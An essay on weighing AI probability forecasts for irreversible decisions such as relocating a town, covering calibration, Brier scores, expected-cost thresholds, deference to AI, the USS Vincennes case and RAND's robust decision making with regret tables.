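# Deciding how much to trust AI forecasts when the resulting actions are irreversible

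## What an AI forecast is and when an action cannot be undone

An AI forecaster is a system, usually a large language model with search tools, that gives a probability for a stated future event, such as a government falling by June or a river flooding this winter. The best systems probably now match superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) on ForecastBench, a public test that includes both, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that professionals still finished ahead of the top bots in another tournament this summer, but by a margin too small to mean much. Institutions that could never have hired a panel of superforecasters can now get a probability for almost any risk they face. The difficulty comes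 with actions that cannot be undone if the forecast proves wrong, such as relocating a town, withdrawing life support or launching a strike.

A hypothetical town lies below an unstable slope. Relocating it would cost 100 units and be irreversible. A collapse with people still there would cause a loss of 400 units, including deaths. An AI forecaster gives a 30% chance of collapse within ten years. The example ignores discounting, so a loss in year nine counts as much as a loss tomorrow, and it ignores any damage to an empty site.

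| | Slope collapses within ten years | Slope holds |
|---|---|---|
| Town relocates now | 100 | 100 |
| Town stays | 400 | 0 |

### From a question to a probability

Nobody can score a forecast unless the question is exact. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) writes an event forecast as P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens by a fixed date under a fixed criterion, and I is the information available before the forecast. For the town, somebody must first decide how much rock has to move, and how far, to count as a collapse.

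The system then works in a loop. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one in which a language model takes up to ten steps. At each step, the model can search the web, open a page or query a data source. It keeps a running summary of its probability, its level of confidence, the evidence on either side and the questions still open. It stops when it submits a probability or runs out of steps.

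A forecast depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. Where a betting market exists, Murphy gives the system the market price as a starting point, which helps a good deal. No market trades on the slope, so the forecaster would have to choose a comparison group, such as every slope in the region or only those with fresh cracks. That choice can change the forecast a lot. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at Bridgewater's AI laboratory, lists fixation on a wrong base rate among the reasons single runs are unstable.

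Murphy gives an example run that shows the instability well. The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. The model started at 0.50, representing no information. It first found that attempts at renaming rarely succeed, with a base rate under 1%, and lowered the probability to 0.05. It then found the executive order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised the probability to 0.65. The probability stayed there through seven more steps of inconclusive searching. The model did not combine two facts it had already found, that the site used fixed map images and that people have to edit such images by hand, until it submitted its answer, which was 0.28. The name did not appear on the site in time. In four other runs on the same question, the model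 missed the point about the maps, and the average of all five forecasts was 0.57.

So developers run the system several times and combine the results, which usually helps, though it did not help there. The best way to combine them is not settled. Alur and colleagues first asked a language model to weigh all the forecasts, but it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They then had a supervising model look for points of disagreement and run further searches to resolve them, which did better. When Murphy tried a method modelled on theirs on different questions, the plain average was more accurate.

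The last step is a statistical correction. Language models hedge: Alur and colleagues describe an event with a true probability of 0.85 coming out as 0.6. The usual remedy, Platt scaling, stretches the forecasts away from the middle. It replaces p with a new probability q according to

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b,

where the developer chooses a and b to fit past forecasts whose outcomes are known. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, to take an illustrative case, the town's final 30% would have started as a raw figure of about 36%. The correction is only as good as the resemblance between the past questions and the new one. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, cites an improvement of 0.016 in the bots' Brier score (the error measure explained below) on yes-or-no questions, while Murphy found no clear gain with the strongest model tested.

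Producing such a forecast is quick and cheap. One that involves dozens of searches costs about a dollar, according to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). The blogger Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, paid the same company $8 for a forecast of the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer, which took five minutes and used 212 sources, was 7%. It may well be a good forecast, but nobody can score it before 2040, and the town's ten-year forecast has the same problem.

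### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome cannot show whether a 30% forecast of a slope collapse was accurate, because the slope could either collapse or hold if the forecast were correct. Testing a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events given a 30% chance, about 30% should happen. Suppose a forecaster gave 200 events a 30% chance. If 60 of them happened, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 90 happened, the true frequency was 45%, and anyone who acted on the 30% figure took 1.5 times the risk they thought they were taking.

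The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The town's 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the slope collapses and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it holds. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. In the WorldAtlas case, the average forecast of 0.57 scored 0.32, which is worse than answering 50%. The one sceptical run scored 0.08.

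Both measures are needed because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30 of 100 slopes will collapse, a forecaster that gives 30% for every slope is perfectly calibrated but does not help in deciding which town to move. Its Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster gives 60% for 40 of the slopes, of which 24 collapse, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 collapse. It is just as well calibrated, but it gets a better score of 0.15 because it distinguishes the dangerous slopes from the safer ones. Xu and colleagues favour proper scores such as this one because they reward both discrimination and calibration, and do not reward false confidence.

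Published results often use the Brier index, an easier scale to read, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains that an infallible oracle would score 100 and a forecaster who always says 50-50 would score 50. Superforecasters and the best AI systems score about 69, which corresponds to a Brier score of roughly 0.10 and is far better than guessing but well short of perfect foresight. A forecaster would get the same score by giving a 69% chance to every event that happened and a 31% chance to every event that didn't.

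FutureSearch points out that the Brier score also barely differs between a forecast of 3% and one of 0.3%. If the event does not happen, the forecasts score 0.0009 and 0.000009, both close to a perfect score of 0. But if a disaster would cause a loss of 400, the expected loss is 12 at 3% and 1.2 at 0.3%, a difference that could determine whether a precaution is worth its price.

### Degrees of irreversibility

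Every action is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an afternoon spent playing tennis, which is gone for good but calls for no special caution. For Sunstein, the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect, which is a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, breaks irreversibility down into how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost.

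An action is irreversible, for practical purposes, if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take far more money or effort than the action itself. "Far more" is vague and probably has to be. Withdrawing life support is an extreme case. A military strike is partly reversible, since money can replace a bridge but not the people killed on it. Relocating a town is also less extreme, since people could in principle rebuild on the old site, though at great expense and without the same neighbours, shops and habits. A rich country might manage this where a poor one could not, so reversibility depends partly on who has to undo the action. An irreversible action also need not be serious. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but which hardly anyone misses.

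Doing nothing can be as irreversible as acting, even when an institution is in doubt and wants to keep its options open. If the town stays and the slope collapses, the deaths cannot be undone. Sunstein finds the same problem in climate policy, where waiting for better evidence lets long-lived gases build up in the atmosphere, while acting early commits money irrecoverably to equipment. Because every option may lead to irreversible losses, identifying one such loss does not settle the choice.

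Relocating the town is immediately and certainly irreversible, whereas staying becomes irreversible only if the slope collapses, on a date nobody knows. Until then, the people who stayed can still leave. How useful that is depends on whether they would learn of the danger in time, which the 30% forecast does not measure.

### What a probability leaves open

The 30% leaves other things out as well. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute, uses the term deep uncertainty for situations in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

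1. the models that describe how the main forces in a system relate to each other;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables;
3. how to value the possible outcomes against one another.

An AI forecast gives the probability of a single event. The town's engineers would also like to know whether drains would steady the slope, how far the debris would run, and whether a collapse would come with a week's warning or none. The DMDU Society, the professional association for decision-making under deep uncertainty, refers to this kind of knowledge in its definition of deep uncertainty as "the system model that relates action to consequences", which a probability of collapse alone does not provide.

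One can also put those questions to the forecaster. They call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if something else occurs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, which Alexander illustrates with elections and which also applies to slopes. Towns tend to drain the slopes that are already moving, so drained slopes may collapse more often than undrained ones even if drainage works. A perfectly accurate forecast of collapse "given drainage" would then make the drains look harmful.

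A forecast cannot settle a disagreement about values. The figure of 400 puts deaths and wrecked houses on the same scale as the cost of moving, and a family that has farmed the valley for generations may not accept that 100 covers what it would lose, however much anyone learns about the rock.

The parties may also disagree about the 30% itself. A geologist who has measured this slope for years may say 5%. RAND objects to what it calls "predict-then-act" planning because it breeds overconfidence in experts and distrust in the public. A defender of AI forecasting can fairly reply that a system with a long record of scored forecasts gives the parties a reason to converge on its number, which a confident expert without such a record does not. That seems right for the kinds of forecasts the record covers, but the statistical questions in Murphy's test ran for 7, 30 or 90 days, and the town needs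 a ten-year forecast.

### Four views and the facts that divide them

People disagree about what the town should do with its 30% forecast. One view is that it should act on the most accurate probability it can get, whoever or whatever produced it, and take the course with the lower expected loss. Another, close to RAND's, is that it should look for an action that turns out tolerably even if the forecast is badly wrong. Others would delay the commitment while there is still something to learn, a position Sunstein traces to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and their example of a redwood forest that loggers want to fell. And some would refuse to move anyone based on a number without reasons that people can examine, partly because, as Harford argues, working through a forecast is often as useful as the final figure.

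People who hold these views disagree about facts as well as values. They disagree about whether AI forecasters are accurate on the questions that decide irreversible actions, which are often rare, slow or conditional, or only on the questions common in tests. They also disagree about whether five systems that all forecast 30% give more assurance than one. It also matters whether the officials who sign the relocation order check the forecast or simply pass it along. Another question is whether anyone can still check a forecast after acting on it. After the town is relocated, people can still see whether the slope collapses, but after doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

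## The case for acting on the most accurate probability available

People who want the town to act on the most accurate probability accept that relocation is irreversible. They think the town should count this as a downside of relocating, then use the same decision rule as for any other action.

### The action threshold

Let C be the cost of relocating, L the loss if the slope collapses on an inhabited town, and p the probability of a collapse. Relocating costs C whatever happens. Staying costs L if the slope collapses and nothing if it holds, so its expected cost is pL. Relocating is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, or

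p > C / L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. For the town, it is 100/400, or 25%. At the forecast probability of 30%, the expected cost of staying is 120 and the cost of relocating is 100, so the town should relocate.

Irreversibility can change this answer through C or L. Suppose the residents decide that 100 covers the building work but not the loss of a place they can never return to, and they raise C to 130. The threshold rises to 32.5%, and staying is now the better choice on the same forecast. If they decide instead that 400 undervalues the deaths and raise L to 500, the threshold falls to 20%. On this view, once they have included irreversibility in the costs, they can't also demand extra certainty before moving. That would count it twice and ignore that deaths in a collapse are irreversible too.

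The rule can lead to the wrong choice if the probability is inaccurate. If events that this forecaster gives a 30% chance happen only 20% of the time, staying costs 80 on average, less than the 100 it costs to relocate, so the town should stay. The most accurate probability available may therefore be a corrected version of the system's forecast.

Not every error matters, though. A forecast of 70% could be 40 points too high and relocating would still be right. Errors that change the decision do little harm when the true probability is close to the threshold. If the chance of collapse is really 24%, relocating wastes only 4 units on average. The town's forecast is just 5 points above the threshold, so a fairly small error could change the decision.

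Doubt about the probability doesn't change the expected cost. If the chance of collapse is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, the expected cost of staying is either 80 or 160, which averages 120, the same as for a firm 30%. Someone looking for an action that turns out acceptably even if the forecast is wrong would find this hard to accept. On the expected-cost view, the doubt matters only if the town could reduce it before deciding, which would make delay a third choice.

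### Stating the costs

Institutions often act on forecasts without saying what C and L are. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released in early 2026, shows what can happen. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases, it sent only 48% of the clear emergencies to hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of the trouble came from the service acting as if a needless hospital visit were a worse mistake than missing an emergency, rather than from an inability to recognise emergencies.

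Their main analysis used 576 of the same cases, 64 of them emergencies, and six language models at three reasoning settings each. In one query, the model gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care, with no mention of the consequences of a mistake. In a separate query, it recommended what the patient should do. Some of these second queries stated how bad a missed emergency was compared with a needless visit, at ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

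Yamin and colleagues write the threshold as the harm of a needless referral divided by the combined harm of a needless referral and a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the patient should go to hospital when the probability of an emergency is above one in eleven. The same formula gives the town's threshold. A needless relocation wastes 100, and failing to relocate when necessary loses 300 more than relocating would have, so the threshold is again 100/(100 + 300), or 25%.

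In the comparisons the researchers highlight, the models gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. GPT-5-mini is reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. Telling it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral did not change its ability to recognise emergencies, but it then sent roughly 50% more of them to hospital than ChatGPT Health had, with no more needless referrals.

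Even at the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, so unstated priorities don't explain the whole failure. Some models also followed only loosely what they were told about how bad each kind of error was, which is a reason to ask the system for a probability and apply the threshold separately. Most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could work around this by choosing its threshold from a sample of cases that its own clinicians have reviewed, but a town has no similar set of past collapses. The study supports keeping probabilities separate from judgments about how bad each error is, but it doesn't test the rule on irreversible actions, since a needless trip to hospital is among the most reversible medical decisions.

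### The human alternative

If the town sets the AI forecast aside, it will still act on somebody's probability, stated or not. For anyone who accepts the costs, staying amounts to betting that the chance of collapse is below 25%.

People with experience of grave decisions can be poor at estimating probabilities. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending one of four advanced military education programmes. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if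 they had answered 50% to everything.

The errors at the low end are more worrying for the town. Statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. An official who put the chance of collapse at 10% would keep the town where it is, at an expected cost of 40. If that estimate were as far off as those in the survey, the true expected cost would be 128, and the town should have moved.

Friedman also had a random subset of the officials spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they began. They scored 0.274 on average, better than the 0.291 for the rest, almost entirely because they were more cautious. They would still have done better by answering 50% every time.

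None of this evidence directly compares officials with AI forecasters. The officials answered the survey quickly and without staff, mostly about present facts, and Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. More careful analysis may not be overconfident in the same way. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. But the survey is evidence against treating an experienced official's hunch as the safe option whenever a forecast looks doubtful.

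### The argument for full deference

Supporters of full deference argue that an official should not even average the AI's 30% with their own estimate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this position AI preemptionism, the view that the output of a system known to be more reliable should replace the user's own reasons for a belief rather than be weighed together with them. It extends the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of trust in human authorities in *Epistemic Authority*. The argument is that if a forecaster reliably does better than you, moving from its answer towards yours will on average take you further from the truth.

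This is exactly right if the AI forecaster is calibrated and has already made full use of everything the official knows, so that 30% is the correct probability given all the evidence either of them has. Using any other figure f then worsens the expected Brier score by (0.3 − f)². An official who privately thinks 10% and averages the two figures arrives at 20%, which raises the expected score only from 0.21 to 0.22. But 20% is below the threshold, so the town stays, at an expected cost of 120 instead of 100.

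Being less accurate overall is no reason to ignore an official who knows something the AI does not. Suppose the AI's probabilities typically miss the best achievable figure by 10 percentage points and a geologist's miss it by 20, with no bias in either direction. If their errors are unrelated, the best blend gives the geologist a weight of 20% and cuts the typical error to about 9 points, while a plain average would raise it to about 11. As their errors become more correlated, the geologist's best weight shrinks, reaching zero at a correlation of 0.5. Above that, any positive weight on the geologist makes the forecast worse.

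So a lot depends on whether people and AI systems make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues note that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who is redundant. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

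This makes blending less attractive, but it doesn't show that officials should defer to every AI they are offered. Byun and Wilder consider someone who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. They prove that when the AI's errors are positively correlated with the person's own, that person can be sure of gaining from the AI only if its minimum accuracy is high enough, and their own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the correlation. The case for full deference therefore depends on the forecaster having a known record.

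In practice, people tend to be bad at combining their own judgment with an AI's. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that where the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation. Where the person was better, the combination helped by a similar amount. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people advised by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time, even though they had information about its accuracy and confidence. They would have done about as well as the model by following it every time. These are good reasons not to let officials adjust forecasts by intuition, but they don't apply to a fixed formula that gives the geologist a weight of 20%.

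Lange rejects full deference, partly because an opaque system gives users no reasons that could replace their own. Lange would instead have users defer by default, except in four situations: the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. A defender of acting on the most accurate probability can accept all four exceptions, because in each the AI's probability may not be the most accurate one. If the geologist found a fresh crack this morning, the town can add it to the evidence and ask for a new forecast, which is probably better than raising the old one a few points by hand.

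It is easy to find a reason to disregard an unwelcome forecast. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause that Alexander's movement was funding heavily. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that such systems aren't good at this kind of question, which may well be right, but conceded that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged a cherished view. An institution can partly protect itself by writing down when it will disregard forecasts before it sees them.

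### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. In that paper's account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it. An article published by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says instead that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

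Neither account fits the official inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) states that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this decision was left to human judgement. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a military signal from a plane on the ground and mistakenly attributed it to the airliner, although Aegis had also detected the airliner's civilian signal.

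Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, and the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. But shortly before the captain fired, a crew member began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. The officer advising the captain passed the reports on without checking the display directly in front of him, which would have shown the climb. The captain had known of the aircraft for about four minutes and was fighting a group of small boats at the same time.

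How much the false altitude mattered is uncertain. General George Crist, who headed the US command responsible for the region, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one piece of information was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was low enough to attack either way.

The crew may not have knowingly rejected the machine's output. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, points out that the display had no indicator for climbing or descending, so operators in combat had to compare altitudes from different moments. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who asked for the old number would then have received a correct report of the Navy plane's descent instead of data on the airliner.

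The Vincennes is therefore a weaker example of algorithm aversion than it first appears, and Aegis supplied measurements, not a probability of attack. The case does show how much harm can come from acting on a mistaken human report when a correct machine reading is within sight. An institution that intends to act on the most accurate figure also has to get that figure to the person deciding, in a form they can read in the time they have.

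### One town and one decision

The mayor might object that a good average record is little comfort to a town that will move once or not at all. The slope will either collapse or hold, and residents will experience only that one outcome. The objection has some merit and, as with any single forecast, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome whether the 30% was accurate.

But the mayor has to decide before knowing whether the slope will collapse. Imagine 100 towns with the same costs, each with a well-calibrated 30% forecast. Relocating them all costs 10,000 in total, while if they all stay, about 30 slopes collapse, at a cost of 12,000. About 70 towns would have done better to stay, but none can know in advance that it is one of them.

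A national government paying for all 100 towns has an obvious reason to follow the rule, but a town that bears its own losses needs a different one. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if minimising an expected cost, even in a gamble they take only once. The costs must reflect how bad each outcome would be for the town, not just the money involved. If the town could never recover from a collapse, it should probably enter a cost above 400, which would lower the threshold. Someone who thinks the worst case deserves extra weight even after that will reject one of the conditions, and it isn't obvious that doing so is unreasonable.

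The mayor's objection that the town's case is unique also applies to the alternatives. A geologist's judgement rests on experience of other slopes, and usually nobody has measured its accuracy. If the town rejects the AI forecast for this reason, it still has to make the same decision, possibly with a worse guide.

A more serious worry is that an average can hide errors on the kind of question that matters. Suppose a forecaster has given a 30% chance to each of 1,000 events and 300 of them happened, which is perfect calibration. But 50 of the events were slope collapses, and only 10 of those happened. When this forecaster gives a slope collapse a 30% chance, the better estimate is 20%, and a town that relied on the overall record would relocate when it should stay. The expected-cost rule still works if the town uses 20%, the most accurate probability. But the town could learn that figure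 only from a record on slopes or something very similar, and the expected-cost argument cannot establish whether accuracy on ordinary test questions carries over to decisions this grave.

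## The case for choosing an action that survives a wrong forecast

If nobody knows whether this forecaster's 30% for a slope should be read as 30% or 20%, the town could stop trying to settle the figure and look for an action that would be acceptable either way. Robert Lempert, a policy researcher at RAND, has argued for this approach since the 1990s. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on problems such as climate change, and that people should manage uncertainty through the actions they choose instead of waiting for science to remove it.

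The complaint is largely about how people use predictions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe two ways this can go wrong. The parties may argue over the projection and never get to the solutions, as the town council could do for years over the geologist's 5% and the AI's 30%. Or they may trust the projection and choose something that fails when the future turns out differently. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) adds that experts have an incentive to sound surer than they are when advice rests on a consensus prediction.

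Both works support these claims about how institutions behave more by argument and example than by measurement. Lempert and colleagues also accept that acting on a prediction works well when it is accurate and uncontroversial. They could therefore agree with much of the expected-cost view and still deny that a ten-year forecast for one slope meets those conditions.

### Working backwards from the action

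In RAND's method, robust decision making, an action is robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. The method still uses forecasts. Lempert and Popper describe it as a way of deciding with "a large number of highly imperfect forecasts of the future".

The people involved begin by writing down what they want, what they could do, what they don't know and how these things connect. Suppose the town can relocate now, never relocate, or put instruments on the slope and relocate if they give a warning. It doesn't know how much rain will fall, how deep the weak layer goes or how quickly the slope would give way.

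Analysts then run each action through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. Nobody has to say which run is most likely. The decision-makers define failure, for example as any deaths, and the analysts mark each run as a success or a failure.

The next step, scenario discovery, is a statistical search for conditions that the failures share. Suppose monitoring fails in 300 of 1,000 runs. The search might find that 270 of the failures, but only 30 of the successes, involve very heavy rain on already saturated ground. A longer description would catch some of the 30 failures this one misses, but a council can remember this one and act on it.

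The town can now compare the actions and revise them. It might add a rule that people sleep elsewhere during such rain, or move the school and the lowest street first. The analysts then run the revised action through the futures again. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a climate study that tested taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures, sampled from a much larger set of possible assumptions. The study's last step is to search the larger set for cases that would overturn the recommendation.

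### The Inland Empire water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan, which did not account for climate change, was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use more than sixfold. Starting in 2007, RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) started from projections that combined 21 climate models. These suggested that winter precipitation could rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The researchers tested the water agency's plan in 200 futures, all with declining precipitation, and also varied factors such as the agency's progress on recycling, the price of imported water and how much rain seeped into the ground. They counted the plan as a failure if supplying water and covering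 shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% more than if all the agency's assumptions held. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

Lempert and colleagues report that, in scenario discovery, high costs were likely only when three conditions occurred together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan should do reasonably well. The agency could not have learned this from a probability of drought, however accurate.

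The team then compared nine plans. Keeping the original plan but reviewing reserves and adding measures when they ran low cut the failures from about 120 to 30. Immediately carrying out every proposed improvement removed nearly all the failures, but RAND warned that this might use up a lot of staff time and political goodwill. The agency chose a plan in between, which would expand recycling and the storage of water for dry years immediately and review the other improvements later. That plan failed in 25 futures.

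The drop from 120 to 25 happened inside a model, and the organisation that did the work also wrote the account of its success. The original 120 failures also don't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the team left out every future with more rain. Still, the agency learned which combination of events to prepare for and changed its plan. It also expected many of the local measures to cost less than imported water, so a robust plan might even save money. The town can't expect a similar saving, because the only action that protects it in every collapse costs 100.

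### Stress-testing the 30%

RAND's analysis of terrorism insurance shows how to test a decision that depends on a disputed probability. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial property, and Congress set up a federal guarantee against very large losses. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, nobody could reliably say whether it would save taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND ran a model thousands of times, varying its assumptions, including an insurance-risk firm's estimates of how likely attacks were.

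Of 17 uncertain quantities, the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The researchers plotted these two quantities against each other and found that the guarantee saved money over a very wide area of the plot. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would pay none of the uninsured losses.

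Someone who prefers expected costs could correctly say that the two agencies made a bad prediction and that a better analyst would have estimated the probability that Congress would pay. But the map also showed members of Congress which assumption the answer depended on, so they could judge it for themselves.

The town can treat its AI forecast in the same way. If it can only relocate now or stay, it already knows the threshold probability is 25%. At a probability of 30%, staying is cheaper if the loss is below 333. Smaller errors in both estimates can also combine to make staying cheaper. At a probability of 27% and a loss of 370, staying costs 99.9 on average, just under the 100 for relocating.

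Timing matters if the town discounts future losses. A forecast of collapse "within ten years" could mean next spring or year nine. If the town treats a loss as 3% smaller for each year it is delayed, relocating is no longer cheaper when the collapse would come in year seven or later. Many people would refuse to discount deaths this way, and for them the timing matters less. Timing also affects whether anyone can be moved before the collapse.

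The assumption that matters most is probably about warning. Monitoring costs 100 if the slope gives a usable warning, because the town then relocates, and 400 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability of collapse and w the share of collapses that come with a usable warning. Ignoring false alarms and the price of the instruments, the expected cost of monitoring is

p × (400 − 300w).

Relocating now is cheaper only if p is greater than 100 / (400 − 300w).

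| Share of collapses with a usable warning | Probability of collapse above which relocating now is cheaper than monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| A quarter | 31% |
| Half | 40% |
| Three quarters | 57% |

At the AI's forecast of 30%, monitoring is slightly cheaper even if only one collapse in four gives a usable warning. If half of collapses give one, the town should monitor whether it believes the geologist's 5% or the AI's 30%, so it doesn't yet need to settle which is right. If hardly any do, the two figures lead to different choices, and the town has to decide which to trust. Either way, it would do better to spend the next month finding out how slopes like this one fail than asking for another forecast of the chance of collapse.

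### The regret table

If the town doesn't know how often a warning would come, it can compare the three actions by their regret, which is the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the best action for what happens. If the slope collapses late and without warning, monitoring costs 400 and relocating now would have cost 100, so the regret of monitoring is 300. If the slope holds, relocating wastes 100.

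| | No collapse | Late collapse with warning | Late collapse without warning | Collapse in the first year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Never relocate | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Monitor, and relocate on warning | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A common rule, minimax regret, is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. Here that action is relocating now. Any sensible rule would exclude never relocating, since monitoring does at least as well in all four futures. The table assumes that people could leave before a first-year collapse. If they couldn't, the town might lose the 400 as well as up to 100 already spent on moving, but the largest regret from relocating would still be at most 100.

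Monitoring loses because of the two futures in which the slope gives no usable warning, so the town could look for ways to reduce the loss in those. Suppose it added a rule that people sleep elsewhere whenever heavy rain falls on wet ground. If this limited the loss in either future to 180, mostly from wrecked houses, the regret there would fall to 80. If the disturbed nights added a loss of 10 over the decade, monitoring's largest regret would then be smaller than relocating's. The town would have an option that wasn't on its original list, but it would depend on people still obeying the rule on a wet night in the ninth year.

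### Whether worst-case rules are too cautious

The regret table does not use the 30% chance of collapse, so the answer would still be to relocate now if the chance were 3%, even though the average loss from staying would then be only 12. A country that applied this rule to every slope that could conceivably fail would relocate many communities unnecessarily.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, regard the focus on the worst outcome as an extreme form of risk aversion. They understand its appeal to public bodies, which gain a clear procedure that doesn't rely on disputed probabilities, and planners have used or proposed it for flood defences and waste management. Regret is a better basis for it than cost. If one disaster would be ruinous whatever anybody did, minimising the largest cost would mean choosing the action that made that disaster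 least costly, even if the difference were tiny and another action were much better in every other future. Minimising the largest regret avoids this by giving weight to the futures in which the choice makes a difference.

Anderson and Zachary compare the two rules in a simple case with three possible decisions and two equally likely futures, drawing each of the six costs at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost gives an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gives 0.329. Choosing the lowest expected cost, which requires knowing that the futures are equally likely, gives 0.325. Minimising regret without using the probabilities therefore adds only about 1% to the average cost. The increase can be far larger when one future is much more likely than the other, as in the town's case at 3%.

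A planner can keep some of the caution without ignoring the forecast by accepting a range of probabilities and guarding against the worst one within it, a version Anderson and Zachary also consider. The expected regret of relocating is 100 × (1 − p), which is largest at the bottom of the range. The expected regret of staying is 300 × p, which is largest at the top. If the town trusts its forecast to within 10 points, so that p is between 20% and 40%, the largest expected regret is 80 for relocating and 120 for staying, so it should relocate. If the forecast were 3% and the range 1% to 6%, the figures would be 99 and 18, and it should stay. With no limits on p, they are 100 and 300, as in the regret table.

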